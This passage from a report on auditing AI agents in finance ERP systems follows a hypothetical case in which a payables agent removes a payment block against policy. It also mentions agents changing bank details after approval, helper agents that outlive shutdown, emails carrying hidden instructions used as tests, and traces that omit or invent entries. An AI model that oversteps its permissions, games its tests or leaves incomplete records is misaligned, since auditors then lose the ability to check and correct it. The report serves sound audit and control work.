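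These findings can both be true, because an auditor who accepts contradictory evidence has to reopen a conclusion, while a clerk who accepts the agent's recommendation can move on to the next invoice. Reviewers in accounts payable are usually in the clerk's position, so automation bias is probably the greater danger there. None of these experiments measured how many wrong ERP postings accountants catch, so the 60% in the manufacturer's example remains a guess.

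### When the reviewer sees only the agent's summary

Suppose the manufacturer now requires a person to approve each blocked invoice before its agent releases it. On March 9, the agent sends Karen Holt a request: "Supplier has confirmed the remaining 100 units. Price within tolerance. Recommend release." Holt has 79 other requests that day and clicks "Approve". The log records her name, the time and the word "approved".

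The log would look the same if Holt had opened the goods receipt, seen that only 3,900 units had arrived and found a good reason to pay anyway. An auditor who tests only whether someone approved each release would pass it in either case. But Holt's approval provided almost no check on the agent, because every fact she used came from the agent.

Opening the supplier's email would not have helped Holt much, because the email and the summary both rest on the supplier's word. She could still mistake them for two independent sources. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists made this kind of mistake, treating an AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent when they weren't. Holt needs the warehouse's record as an independent check.

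Under COSO's definition, a company that approves entries this way is relying on the agent. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* says IT general controls become significantly more important when a company relies on AI in this way. If Holt approves whatever the agent recommends, the people who can change the agent's instructions effectively decide what she approves.

A better summary of an agent's work may not stop reviewers from missing mistakes. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed record of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

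IDC recommends explaining AI decisions more clearly and showing the AI's information next to the original documents. The second suggestion looks more useful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when they made the answer easy to check. A screen with "3,900 received, 4,000 billed" in large type would help Holt more than a paragraph on the agent's reasoning.

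The approval must also apply to the payment the company actually makes. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes systems that tie an approval to the exact amount, recipient and account. Without that tie, Holt could approve $48,200 for the supplier, and the agent could then change the bank account.

### Evidence that a review was real

A company can record how its reviewers work as well as what they approve. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers refer items to someone else or override the agent, and how many planted errors they find. The manufacturer's 1,600 reviews come to 80 per working day. If one clerk approves all 80 in 27 minutes, each review takes about 20 seconds on average, which is hardly enough time to compare an order, a receipt and an invoice.

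| Evidence | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Approvals seconds apart | A clerk can leave an invoice open during lunch |
| Source documents opened | Nobody opened the goods receipt | Opening a document doesn't prove that the clerk understood it |
| Rejection rate | No rejections for months | A very accurate agent gives few reasons to reject |
| Written reason | The same words as the agent's summary | A clerk can paste in a standard phrase |
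| Planted errors found | Few or none | Clerks may learn to recognize the test invoices |

Review time can show that nobody read the documents if it is implausibly short, but it can't confirm that somebody did. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between a worker's total time and accuracy, although slower workers were more accurate once the analysis allowed for differences such as age and attitude to AI.

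Reviewers can also check actively and still miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected results, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more defects on some than on others. An auditor should therefore check whether the reviewer opened the document that would have revealed the error. For an invoice that exceeds the receipt, that document is the receipt.

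A rejection rate is useful only alongside an estimate of how many items were wrong. In the manufacturer's example, reviewers who caught 48 errors and rejected nothing else would have a rejection rate of 3%. A rate of 10% wouldn't necessarily be better, because reviewers who distrust the agent might reject good invoices.

The manufacturer could measure the catch rate directly by adding 20 invoices with known errors to the queue each month, with a safeguard in the ERP system that prevents their payment. If the clerks find 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few invoices the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. A year of tests would narrow that range considerably. Some of the invoices should break a policy, because a test with only altered digits would overstate the catch rate.

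The company can also make reviewers decide before they see the agent's recommendation. Earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. Holt, for example, might have to enter the quantity received before the screen shows the agent's advice. The log would then contain a figure she had looked up herself, which is much better evidence than a click. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that compulsory checks like this take time, can become a formality, and may make people stick to a wrong first answer. The company could require these checks for a sample of ordinary invoices and for every release of a block.

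### Approving each entry or supervising the process

IDC expects companies to move gradually to what it calls a human-on-the-loop model, in which employees design, monitor and improve the process instead of checking individual transactions. The best argument for this is the 92 errors that the manufacturer's reviewers never see. Suppose 40 of them have the same cause, such as an instruction that makes the agent record repair costs as machinery. A clerk working through the review queue might never notice the pattern, but an employee who finds it by sampling the agent's postings can prevent 40 errors a month with one correction.

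Cost is another reason to check whether human review works. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent. Pan accepts that the share will differ elsewhere, and wants banks to measure whether each human checkpoint catches anything.

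Supervising the process works if the company can find errors and reverse them before they do much harm. If a repair is posted to the wrong account, an accountant can move it before the books close, but money paid to a thief's bank account may be gone by the time anyone spots the pattern. In IT-Online's *Get governance right before scaling AI* (2026), Alex Levine of the research firm Gartner recommends similar conditions for a finance department's first agent, along with a log of every failure and its fix.

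Reid and colleagues also want supervisors to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back its pending actions. Supervisors need to check actual postings too, because if they watch only a dashboard of confidence scores, they are relying on the agent's assessment of itself.

The case for approval beforehand is stronger for payments and unusual entries. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, told The Daily Upside that human approval or several independent authorizations should remain mandatory for high-value or unusual transactions. Paqvalén of Aptitude Software would want a person to approve journal entries prepared by AI before he considered giving it more autonomy. He pointed out that if AI produces a wrong number, his name is on the financial statements, not the vendor's.

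Such approval is useful only if the reviewer has enough time, relevant expertise, evidence that didn't come from the agent, and the authority to refuse. At five minutes each, the manufacturer's 1,600 reviews take about 133 hours a month. If it reviewed only 60 high-risk entries, such as large payments, changes of bank details and first invoices from new suppliers, a reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in 15 hours.

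The company would have to choose those 60 by the harm they could cause, regardless of the agent's confidence, because a first invoice from a fake supplier may be legible and get a 99% confidence score. The other doubtful invoices would still need attention. Fixed rules could hold those with missing goods until the warehouse records a delivery, and clerks could deal with the rest in batches.

Reviewers who only approve an agent's work may gradually lose the skill to judge it. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people to make. If Holt processed 50 randomly chosen invoices a month without the agent, she would stay in practice, and the manufacturer could compare her error rate with the agent's.

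## What should internal audit be able to see?

Internal auditors need a complete list of the agents that can write to the ERP system, and a record of each posting that they can follow without help from the people who run the agent. The list matters as much as the records, because auditors can't request the records of an agent they don't know about.

### The inventory of agents

An inventory entry should let an auditor judge what an agent could do before looking at anything it has done. The hypothetical manufacturer's entry for its payables agent might look like this.

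| Item | Entry for the payables agent |
|---|---|
| Name and version | AP_AGENT_01, instructions version 14 |
| Business owner | Anna Reyes, head of accounts payable, since January 5, 2026 |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to orders and receipts, post them, and resolve blocked ones |
| Accounts | AP_AGENT_01 in S/4HANA, and a login for the invoice mailbox |
| Permissions | Read orders, receipts and emails; post supplier invoices; remove payment blocks |
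| Model and settings | Model name and version; tolerances of 1% on price and 2% on quantity; posts without review above a confidence score of 95 |
| Who can change it | Paul Dietz edits, Anna Reyes approves |
| Links to other agents | None |
| Records | Where the company keeps the agent's traces, and for how long |

The risk is already visible in this entry. The manufacturer's policy is to pay only for goods it has received, but the agent can read suppliers' emails and remove payment blocks, and its purpose includes resolving blocked invoices. An auditor could have asked in January which reasons the agent may accept for removing a block, two months before the agent accepted the email about the 100 missing parts.

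*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to keep track of agents: identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, monitoring that flags problems as they happen, and logs of an agent's inputs and outputs. It suggests attaching an "agent card" to the identifier, with details of the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. The paper was written mainly with regulators and the public in mind, who would need many companies to cooperate to get this information, but a single company can require it from its own departments.

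The company should keep dated versions of the whole entry, not just a history of owners, because the agent's permissions and settings may also change before an auditor examines the March invoice.

Agents that start other agents complicate the inventory. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers that distinguish individual running copies of an agent, because copies of the same agent may do different things. They also describe helper agents that keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. The inventory should therefore record which agents may start others and when those helpers must stop.

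ERP vendors have begun to sell software that keeps an inventory of AI agents. SAPinsider describes SAP's AI Agent Hub as a central inventory of agents, models and tool connections from SAP and other vendors. Such a product is a good starting point, but an auditor shouldn't assume it includes agents that log in with an employee's password.

### Finding agents that nobody listed

The best place to look for unlisted agents is the ledger, because anything that posts has to use an account. Suppose the manufacturer posted 20,000 supplier invoices in March. AP_AGENT_01 posted 17,900 of them, clerks posted 1,600 under their own names, and the shared service account SVC_AP posted 500. Only the invoice scanner is supposed to post invoices through SVC_AP, but its log contains just 380 of the 500. Some other program, or a person with the password, posted the remaining 120.

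Auditors can also compare the inventory with the identity service's list of programs registered to obtain tokens for the ERP system. The service can show who approved each program and when it last used a token. An auditor would ask about any program without an owner, and about tokens in Karen Holt's name from a week she was on vacation. But an agent that uses a shared account's stored password may never request a token, and AWS says many early integrations with SAP rely on such an account.

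If an agent works under an employee's account, its speed may reveal it. Holt normally needs about five minutes for an invoice. If her account posted 400 invoices in 50 minutes, or one every 7.5 seconds, she probably didn't enter them by hand. She might have uploaded a spreadsheet, though, so the auditor should ask her before concluding that an agent posted them. The auditor should also ask about postings made at night or on days when the employee never logged in.

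None of these methods would find an employee who uses a general-purpose model to prepare journal entries and then uploads the file personally. The auditor could look in accounts payable for invoices from AI companies and ask the departments that pay them what they use the models for. Expense claims are worth searching too, because a $20 monthly subscription is easy to put on a company card.

### The minimum record for one posting

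On March 9 the agent posted the invoice at 9:14 and removed the payment block at 9:16. The table lists the minimum a record of those two minutes should contain. Some fields can refer to data in other systems, as long as the company keeps that data.

| Field | Record for March 9 | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | AP-0309-0147, in the trace and on the ledger document | Do these records concern the same event? |
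| Agent and version | AP_AGENT_01, instructions version 14, model name and version | Which software made the decision? |
| Execution identity | AP_AGENT_01 | Whose permissions did the ERP system check? |
| Person represented | Karen Holt, who asked at 8:50 for the morning's invoices to be processed | For whom was the agent working? |
| Permission in force | Post supplier invoices and remove payment blocks | Could the agent properly do this on that day? |
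| Documents read | Order for 4,000 units, receipt for 3,900, invoice for $48,200, supplier's email | What evidence did the agent have? |
| Tools called | "post_invoice" at 9:14, "search_mailbox" at 9:15, "release_block" at 9:16, with inputs and results | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Rule applied | Quantity tolerance of 2%, exceeded at 2.6%; no rule for accepting a promised delivery | Did company policy allow it? |
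| Approval | None | Did anyone with authority agree? |
| Ledger document number | The invoice's number, and that of the change document for the block | Where is the result in the accounts? |

An auditor could write most of the finding from the rows on the rule and the approval. The agent exceeded the tolerance, no rule covered its reason, and nobody approved the release.

Holt's request at 8:50 doesn't count as approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company rule that the user must approve each outgoing email beforehand, naming the recipient and identifying the exact attachment. By that standard, an approval to release the block would have to name this invoice and the quantity missing, and Holt's general request to process the morning's invoices named neither.

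If nobody approved the release, the record should contain the word "none", because an empty field could also mean that the software failed to save the approval.

*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) separates the records a company saves before an action from those it saves afterwards. The earlier records, such as the permission, the limits and any approval, explain why the system allowed the action. The later ones, such as the payment and the reconciliation, show the result. If the manufacturer saves the earlier records before the block comes off, nobody can add a better justification in April, when an accountant asks about the $1,200 in the clearing account.

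More complicated arrangements need more log fields. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry for one tool call that also identifies the policy version that allowed the call and the agent's plan at that moment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the whole delegation chain as it stood at the time of the call, since a permission may have changed between the first agent and the last. It finds that links showing which step depended on which take the most resources to store and search. A company whose orchestrator directs five agents needs these links, though a company with one payables agent can probably do without them.

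### Can an auditor reach a verdict from the record?

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five properties that a record needs before an auditor can defend a conclusion based on it. The manufacturer's record could lack any one of them and still look complete.

| Property | What the auditor needs to know | How the March 9 record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | It includes the call to "release_block" but not the invoice number |
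| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | It omits an earlier attempt that the ERP system refused |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | It omits the quantity received |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | It identifies the agent but not Holt or Reyes |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Dietz can edit it |

Policy checkability is the most useful of these ideas for an internal auditor. In this scheme, an action can comply with a rule, violate it, or be undecidable from the record. One missing field can make every transaction undecidable under a rule, no matter how much else the company logs. If the manufacturer's software never saved the quantity received, an auditor with 17,900 detailed records couldn't test any of them against the policy on partial deliveries.

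The paper also proposes a short disclosure, the Auditability Card, with one question on each property and a sixth on what happens if the logs are missing. A company could ask a vendor these six questions before buying an agent.

Nian and colleagues support their proposal with three sets of tests. In the first, they scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. The scan shows that the projects were careless about security, but it doesn't measure the quality of their records.

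Researchers ran more relevant tests on a gate that checks each tool call before it runs. The gate blocked all 48 attacks they tried and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also wrote a signed record of each call and typically added 8.3 milliseconds per call. If the manufacturer's agent made five calls for each of 20,000 invoices in a month, the gate would add about 14 minutes of waiting in total, so the delay is a weak reason for not having such a record.

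The remaining tests concerned lost logs. The researchers hid a statistical pattern in each agent's text so that an auditor could later tell which agent had written what. After they removed all the agents' names from the text, the method identified the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods, but that is still too unreliable for an auditor to base a finding on.

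All three sets of tests used the group's own tools, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully audited a working system. The five properties are still a useful checklist, because their value doesn't depend on the tests.

### AWS's framework for SAP

AWS published its framework for agents on SAP systems in July 2026, with public sample code. According to Help Net Security, the framework has features for nearly everything an auditor would ask for: separate identities, limits on what the agent can do, a permanent record, and a gradual increase in autonomy.

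#### Identities

The agent logs in with its own service account when it works alone. When a person steps in, the framework passes that person's verified identity to SAP, so the log can show which actions the agent took and which a person approved.

If a case needs approval, the framework sends the approver an email and waits for a reply. A reply is weaker evidence of identity than a login, because someone else may have access to the approver's mailbox. An auditor should closely test how the framework establishes who replied before it records a name.

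#### Limits before the call reaches SAP

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor, so AWS puts the limits in a gateway outside the model. The gateway checks who is making the request, which tool they are asking to use, what they would use it on, and under what circumstances.

This protection depends on how well the rules are written. The example rule, a $50,000 limit on journal entries, wouldn't have stopped the manufacturer's agent, because the invoice was for $48,200 and the questionable step was removing a block. The manufacturer would need a rule against removing a block while goods are missing. The gateway would also have to get the received quantity from SAP rather than from the agent, or the check would still depend on the model.

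Customers can write these rules in plain English or in Cedar, AWS's language for permissions. The software flags rules that grant too much or too little. The auditor should read the Cedar version, because the gateway enforces that version.

#### The record

The framework stores the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the cases it refers to people, those people's decisions and the outcomes. ERP Today's *AWS Is Giving SAP Agents a Rulebook for ERP Exceptions* adds that the record includes timestamps and SAP transaction references. With those references, an auditor would not have to match a trace to a ledger entry by time. An auditor would still want to confirm that the framework saves the version of the written procedure the agent followed, because the business team can edit the procedure.

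AWS describes these records as immutable and append-only, meaning the system can add entries but never change or remove them. They are stored in DynamoDB, a database that ordinarily lets authorized programs overwrite or delete entries. Whether the records are permanent therefore depends on who has permission to change or delete them in the customer's AWS account.

The record also doesn't cover every exception in SAP. By default, the framework checks for new ones every five minutes. If a clerk removed a block two minutes after it appeared, the framework might never detect the block, though SAP's change documents should include the removal.

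#### Staged autonomy

Under the framework, an agent starts by advising people, who take every action themselves. It then acts under supervision, and finally handles cases alone if its confidence is above a threshold. This order is sensible, but in experiments on invoices, a model's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The manufacturer should base each move to the next stage on measured results, and record who approved the move and which results they had seen. The inventory should list the agent's current stage, because auditors would ask different questions about the 9:16 posting if the agent was only supposed to be advising.

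#### What AWS has shown

AWS's evidence from practice comes from one unnamed manufacturer, which used the framework for its purchases of custom tooling. AWS says work that took more than 30 days per close now takes minutes per purchase order. These figures are hard to compare because one covers the whole close and the other a single order. At ten minutes each, 1,000 orders processed one after another would take about a week of running day and night. That would still save staff time, since the agent does the work.

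In this case the agent created parked entries, which SAP saves but doesn't post until someone in finance approves them. The example is therefore evidence that the framework can prepare entries quickly, but not that it can safely post them without approval, or that an auditor has ever reconstructed a posting from its record.

In May, AWS (2026) announced a connector through which agents can create, change and delete SAP finance documents. AWS's monitoring service covers, at best, the actions that pass through this connector, and would miss an agent that reached SAP by another route. AWS's promise of "complete visibility into agent actions" is therefore too broad.

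### Who writes the record

The software that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's trace. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The researchers also found incomplete records that they hadn't altered. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model makes several at once, the software rejects them and prompts the model again, but it saves neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Nothing in those records was false, and a reader had no way to notice the gap. Of 365 unaltered records in the study, only 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

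#### Seals

A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code computed from the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, the codes no longer match. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to another coding agent, then made the agent's software leave out a reply or invent a sentence while writing the record. The chain still passed its check in all 28 runs, because the check can detect changes made after an entry is written but not whether the entry was true when written.

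Careful reading didn't solve the problem either. One of the better AI models flagged 49% of the records that the researchers had altered, and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

#### A second record

A second record, kept outside the agent's software, did work. It captured everything that passed between that software and the model. By comparing it with the software's own record, the researchers found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were coding tasks in a test environment, so the rates may differ for an agent in a finance department. Accountants already use the same principle when they compare the company's cash account with the bank's statement.

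The manufacturer already has independent records of the block's removal and of the supplier's email. But the agent's exchange with the model, including the text it received and the instructions that came with it, may exist only in the trace. The company could send that traffic through a gateway that another team runs and keep a copy there.

An independent record matters most when the company claims that something never happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that a company has to rule out unrecorded actions to show that every action had a valid approval. A list of approved actions from the team that runs the agent can't rule them out.

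#### Complete and incomplete records

An authentic record can still be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that checks web pages by computing a code from each one. In 74 cases, the company's tool stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its own limit. The codes were correct but may have covered only part of each page.

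The same could happen with the supplier's email. If the agent's software saved only the first 1,000 characters, the record might include the promise to deliver tomorrow but omit a later line that made delivery depend on customs clearance. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record state whether the capture finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

The researchers also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, assuming the auditors use a second agent from the same model family and rely on the provider's logs. The figure depends on values the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how real audits perform.

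### Access, privacy and cost

Internal auditors should have their own read-only access to these records. If they have to ask Dietz for an export, he learns which invoices they are examining and decides what to include. Their access should cover the agent's instructions and settings, the history of changes to both, the agent's traces, and the gateway's log. If a vendor holds the traces, the company should write this access into the contract before switching the agent on.

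Internal auditors shouldn't be able to change the agent or its records. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* similarly leaves management in control of the record but lets internal audit replay the checks that preceded an action. Replaying the fixed rules on the saved data would show whether the ERP system should have blocked an invoice, but not why the model relied on an email.

A complete record creates a privacy risk. It can contain employees' names, suppliers' bank details and sometimes the tokens that programs use to log in, which would make it valuable to a thief. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much detail each reader sees and how many records they can open. At the manufacturer, auditors could see the account, amount, rule and approval for every invoice, which is enough to search for unusual cases. They would open the emails only for the invoices they picked,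 and the system would log their reason.

Chan and colleagues also point out that a company can monitor an agent as it works without storing anything. This protects privacy and may stop an obvious mistake. But if the manufacturer kept nothing, an auditor who arrived in October would find no record of the March 9 decision.

Connecting the records is likely to cost more than storing them, because every system the agent uses has to pass on the shared identifier, including old import programs that people are reluctant to change. Even if each invoice produced two megabytes of records, 20,000 invoices a month would need only about 480 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. The manufacturer could begin with the actions that can do the most damage, such as removing blocks and changing bank details.

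### How many companies can see this much?

Adoption figures are a poor guide to how well auditors can see what agents do. IDC's survey counted the companies that use agents in finance but did not measure how many could reconstruct an agent's actions.

The evidence on software, including Dai and colleagues' review of 16 frameworks, suggests that many of them would struggle. Nian and colleagues reviewed earlier research and tools for overseeing agents and found only two approaches with any protection against tampering. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents could be easier to follow than employees in some ways, because developers can make them record their activities automatically, but that visibility into them remains limited.

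Most of this evidence comes from research projects and open-source tools. An agent built into an ERP system may leave better records, since the system already keeps change documents and checks permissions. A company that built its own agent from an open-source framework has more reason to worry about the quality of its agent's records.

A company can test fairly easily how well it can trace what its agents did. Acciarri and Sullivan suggest asking whether the company could reconstruct a randomly chosen agent transaction across every system involved. Reid and colleagues describe a fuller test, in which reviewers explain what happened in a sample of completed runs, why it happened and where someone could have stepped in. The company then records how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took and which handovers they missed.

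Suppose the manufacturer's auditors try this with 25 postings and can fully reconstruct 15. If eight of the ten failures occurred because the trace had no invoice number, the manufacturer should add invoice numbers to the trace before it buys another monitoring tool.

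## How can auditors test an agent whose behaviour varies?

Auditors can test a fixed rule in an ERP system once and rely on the result for years, as long as nobody changes the rule. An agent may treat the same invoice differently on two runs, and its vendor may change the model without telling anyone. Auditors therefore need larger samples, several kinds of test, and a way to detect changes to the agent.

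### Why one test is enough for a fixed rule

The hypothetical manufacturer's matching rule blocks an invoice if the quantity billed is more than 2% above the quantity received. An auditor can test the rule with two invoices, one just inside the tolerance and one just outside. If the system passes the first and blocks the second, it should apply the rule the same way to the next 20,000 invoices, because the program makes the same comparison every time.

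*AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control, lets auditors carry such a result forward from year to year, a practice it calls benchmarking, because a fully automated control generally doesn't break down through human failure. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor can conclude without repeating the test that the control still works. To do so, the auditor must keep testing the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations, find them effective, and verify that the automated control hasn't changed since the baseline.

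A control can change even if nobody changes the program. The PCAOB's example is an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. At the manufacturer, raising the tolerance from 2% to 3% would also change the control without changing the program.

Benchmarking works best if the auditor can match the control to a defined program that rarely changes, and if a reliable report shows the program's last compilation date. The PCAOB doesn't specify how long a baseline lasts. Protiviti (2022) considers three years generally appropriate, and warns that auditors typically can't benchmark controls in high-risk areas such as revenue. New kinds of input can also make a baseline out of date. For example, a control designed for positive amounts may stop working when negative ones appear, as could happen when the manufacturer first receives a credit note from a supplier.

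### Which assumption fails for an agent

Benchmarking assumes that the same input always produces the same result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that repeated runs of one test on an agent may differ in the final output, the tools the agent uses, or its reasoning.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how much agents' behaviour varies by giving GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each of 100 invented financial operations cases three times. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs on a case reached its most common decision. But a case still scores 67% when one of its three runs reaches a different decision, so decisions may have varied on as many as 15% of cases for one model and 17% for the other. The steps varied much more, with only 45% to 52% of runs following the most common sequence of tool calls, inputs and results. The lowest possible figure with three runs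 is 33%.

In one case, Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order on all three runs and referred the problem to a person each time. But on the first run it searched for earlier fixes with a phrase that found nothing, while on the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that small models gave the same output every time they repeated a financial task, while a much larger model's output was only 12.5% consistent under identical settings. But even an agent that always gives the same output for the same input may respond differently to an email with slightly different wording.

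The second condition for benchmarking is also hard to meet, because a customer has no compilation date for a model that runs on the vendor's computers. Khatchadourian notes that even if every recorded setting stays the same, the provider's computation may not be identical.

The auditor can still benchmark the fixed limits around the agent. If the ERP system blocks any invoice with more than $500 of goods missing, whoever tries to release it, the auditor can test that limit once and then watch for changes to it. This is a practical reason to put important limits outside the model, where they stay easy to audit however often the model changes.

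### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor picks *n* of the agent's postings at random, checks them against independent evidence and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest error rate the sample can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

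The table applies the formula to the 18,400 invoices that the manufacturer's agent posts without review each month.

| Items checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 2,080 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 900 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 180 |
| 598 | 0.5% | about 90 |

Auditors often use samples of 25 to 60 for controls that people perform. If an agent posts thousands of invoices and a sample of 25 contains no errors, up to one in nine of its invoices could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, auditors would have to check 598 invoices and find no errors, which would take about 50 hours at five minutes each.

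A good agent could easily fail that test. With a true error rate of 0.1%, it would have a 45% chance of making at least one error in 598 items. An auditor who wants to allow for one error needs 947 items to reach the same conclusion, and should choose that sample size before starting.

The result also holds only for the version of the agent that the auditor sampled. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through March, only about 299 of 598 invoices sampled across the month come from the new version, so the upper bound for the agent now in use is 1%, not 0.5%.

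Test results also depend on the mix of invoices. If 1% of the manufacturer's invoices involve partial deliveries, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of including none. The agent could mishandle all 184 such invoices that month without the test finding an error. If a strike at a supplier then raised the share of partial deliveries to 5%, the agent's overall error rate would rise sharply even though the agent hadn't changed.

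### Six kinds of test

#### Re-performing the whole population

Auditors don't need to sample for anything that a fixed rule can check. The manufacturer's auditor could write a query that compares the quantity billed on all 20,000 invoices with the quantity received by the time the agent acted. The query would list every block the agent removed while goods were missing, including the one on the March 9 invoice.

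KPMG's *Revolutionizing internal controls* (2026) advises companies to prepare for full-population testing because external auditors are moving away from sampling. A company that has checked only 25% of its transactions could learn about errors in the rest from its external auditor.

*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed checks with AI on 1,000 known numerical errors in public companies' financial filings. Each system had to identify both the reported value and the correct one. The fixed checks alone got 86.7% right. The best AI system, which could use the same checks, got 87.7%, and a single agent with access to them got 68.6%. In a smaller test, removing the checks lowered the AI system's score by 27 points with one model and 60 with another.

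The comparison was biased toward the rules because a rule-based engine had originally found those 1,000 errors. It also included no correct filings, so it can't show how often either approach raises false alarms. Still, it gives auditors good reason to use ordinary software for arithmetic and keep AI for checks that rules can't express.

A rule detects only the kinds of error its author anticipated, so a query on quantities would miss the $9,000 repair recorded as a machine. Ghanem and Al-Bander identify two less obvious weaknesses. A rule that reads its data through the same faulty connection as the agent will have the same gaps, and the rule's author may have misunderstood the policy in the same way as the person who configured the agent.

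#### Stratified samples of exceptions

In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the invoices into groups and samples each group. The manufacturer could check 60 partial deliveries, 60 first invoices from new suppliers and 60 invoices for services. If all 60 partial deliveries were correct, the auditor could estimate that the error rate for that group is below 5%. A random sample of all invoices would almost never include enough partial deliveries to support that estimate.

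The auditor should form the groups from ERP data rather than the agent's labels, because an agent that fails to recognize a partial delivery will label its invoice as ordinary. The auditor still needs a plain random sample to find problems in groups that nobody thought to define.

#### Planted test transactions

An auditor can also create an invoice whose correct treatment is known and see what the agent does with it. This is the best way to test rare or unwanted situations, such as a supplier's email with hidden instructions. The tests should run in a copy of the ERP system, or with payment disabled.

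Because an agent's outputs vary, requiring an exact answer every time makes little sense. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* suggests property-based testing, which checks a rule that should hold in every run, such as never removing a block while more than $500 of goods are missing. The auditor can vary the supplier's email (polite, urgent, badly translated, or with a forged delivery note) and look for any version that makes the agent break the rule.

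Planted transactions may mislead the auditor if the test copy has a different prompt, model or set of permissions from the live system. The auditor should also keep the test cases from the people who build the agent, because a good result on a familiar test can prove little. In an experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, an agent gained 55 points on its builder's test but did not improve on new invoices.

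#### Repeated runs on the same case

Running one case several times shows how stable the agent's decision is, but a few runs can easily miss a less common decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the arithmetic for an agent that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs have a 73% chance of all agreeing, and eight runs have a 43% chance. By the same reasoning, an auditor needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer decision at least once.

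The auditor also has to decide what to hold fixed. If the agent queries the live ERP system during a retest, it may find that the warehouse has received the last 100 parts since March 9, and it would then be deciding a different case. Replaying the system's saved answers avoids this, but the agent may make a query it didn't make the first time, so the test needs a rule for queries with no saved answer. The auditor must also undo each run's changes, or the invoice will already be posted when the next run starts.

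An agent that makes the same mistake every time will look perfectly stable, and so can an agent whose records are incomplete. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian recorded 48 runs and then deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from every record. The records still agreed perfectly with each other, but comparing them with a separate record, made as each tool finished, revealed every deletion.

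#### Tracing one entry end to end

A walkthrough of a single posting can reveal a design flaw. The March 9 invoice shows that the agent can release a block for a reason company policy doesn't allow.

But one entry can't show how often this happens, so the auditor would then use the query on quantities to learn whether the agent had released one invoice this way or 184.

#### Process mining

Process mining software uses system logs to reconstruct the path that each transaction took. At the manufacturer, it might show that most invoices went from receipt to posting to payment, but that the agent removed a block on 40 others and no further goods arrived. An auditor might find an unexpected path this way without having written a rule to look for it.

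SAP plans a tool that would compare its agents' runs with approved paths, and compare versions of an agent to see whether performance had worsened. It also plans to anonymize traces or replace names with codes before analysis. This would protect employees and suppliers, but an auditor would need a way to get from a strange path back to the invoice.

Process mining shows the order of events, but not whether there were good reasons for them. An invoice for work nobody did can follow a normal path. The software may also fail to trace a transaction into a system that doesn't record the shared identifier.

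### When to test again

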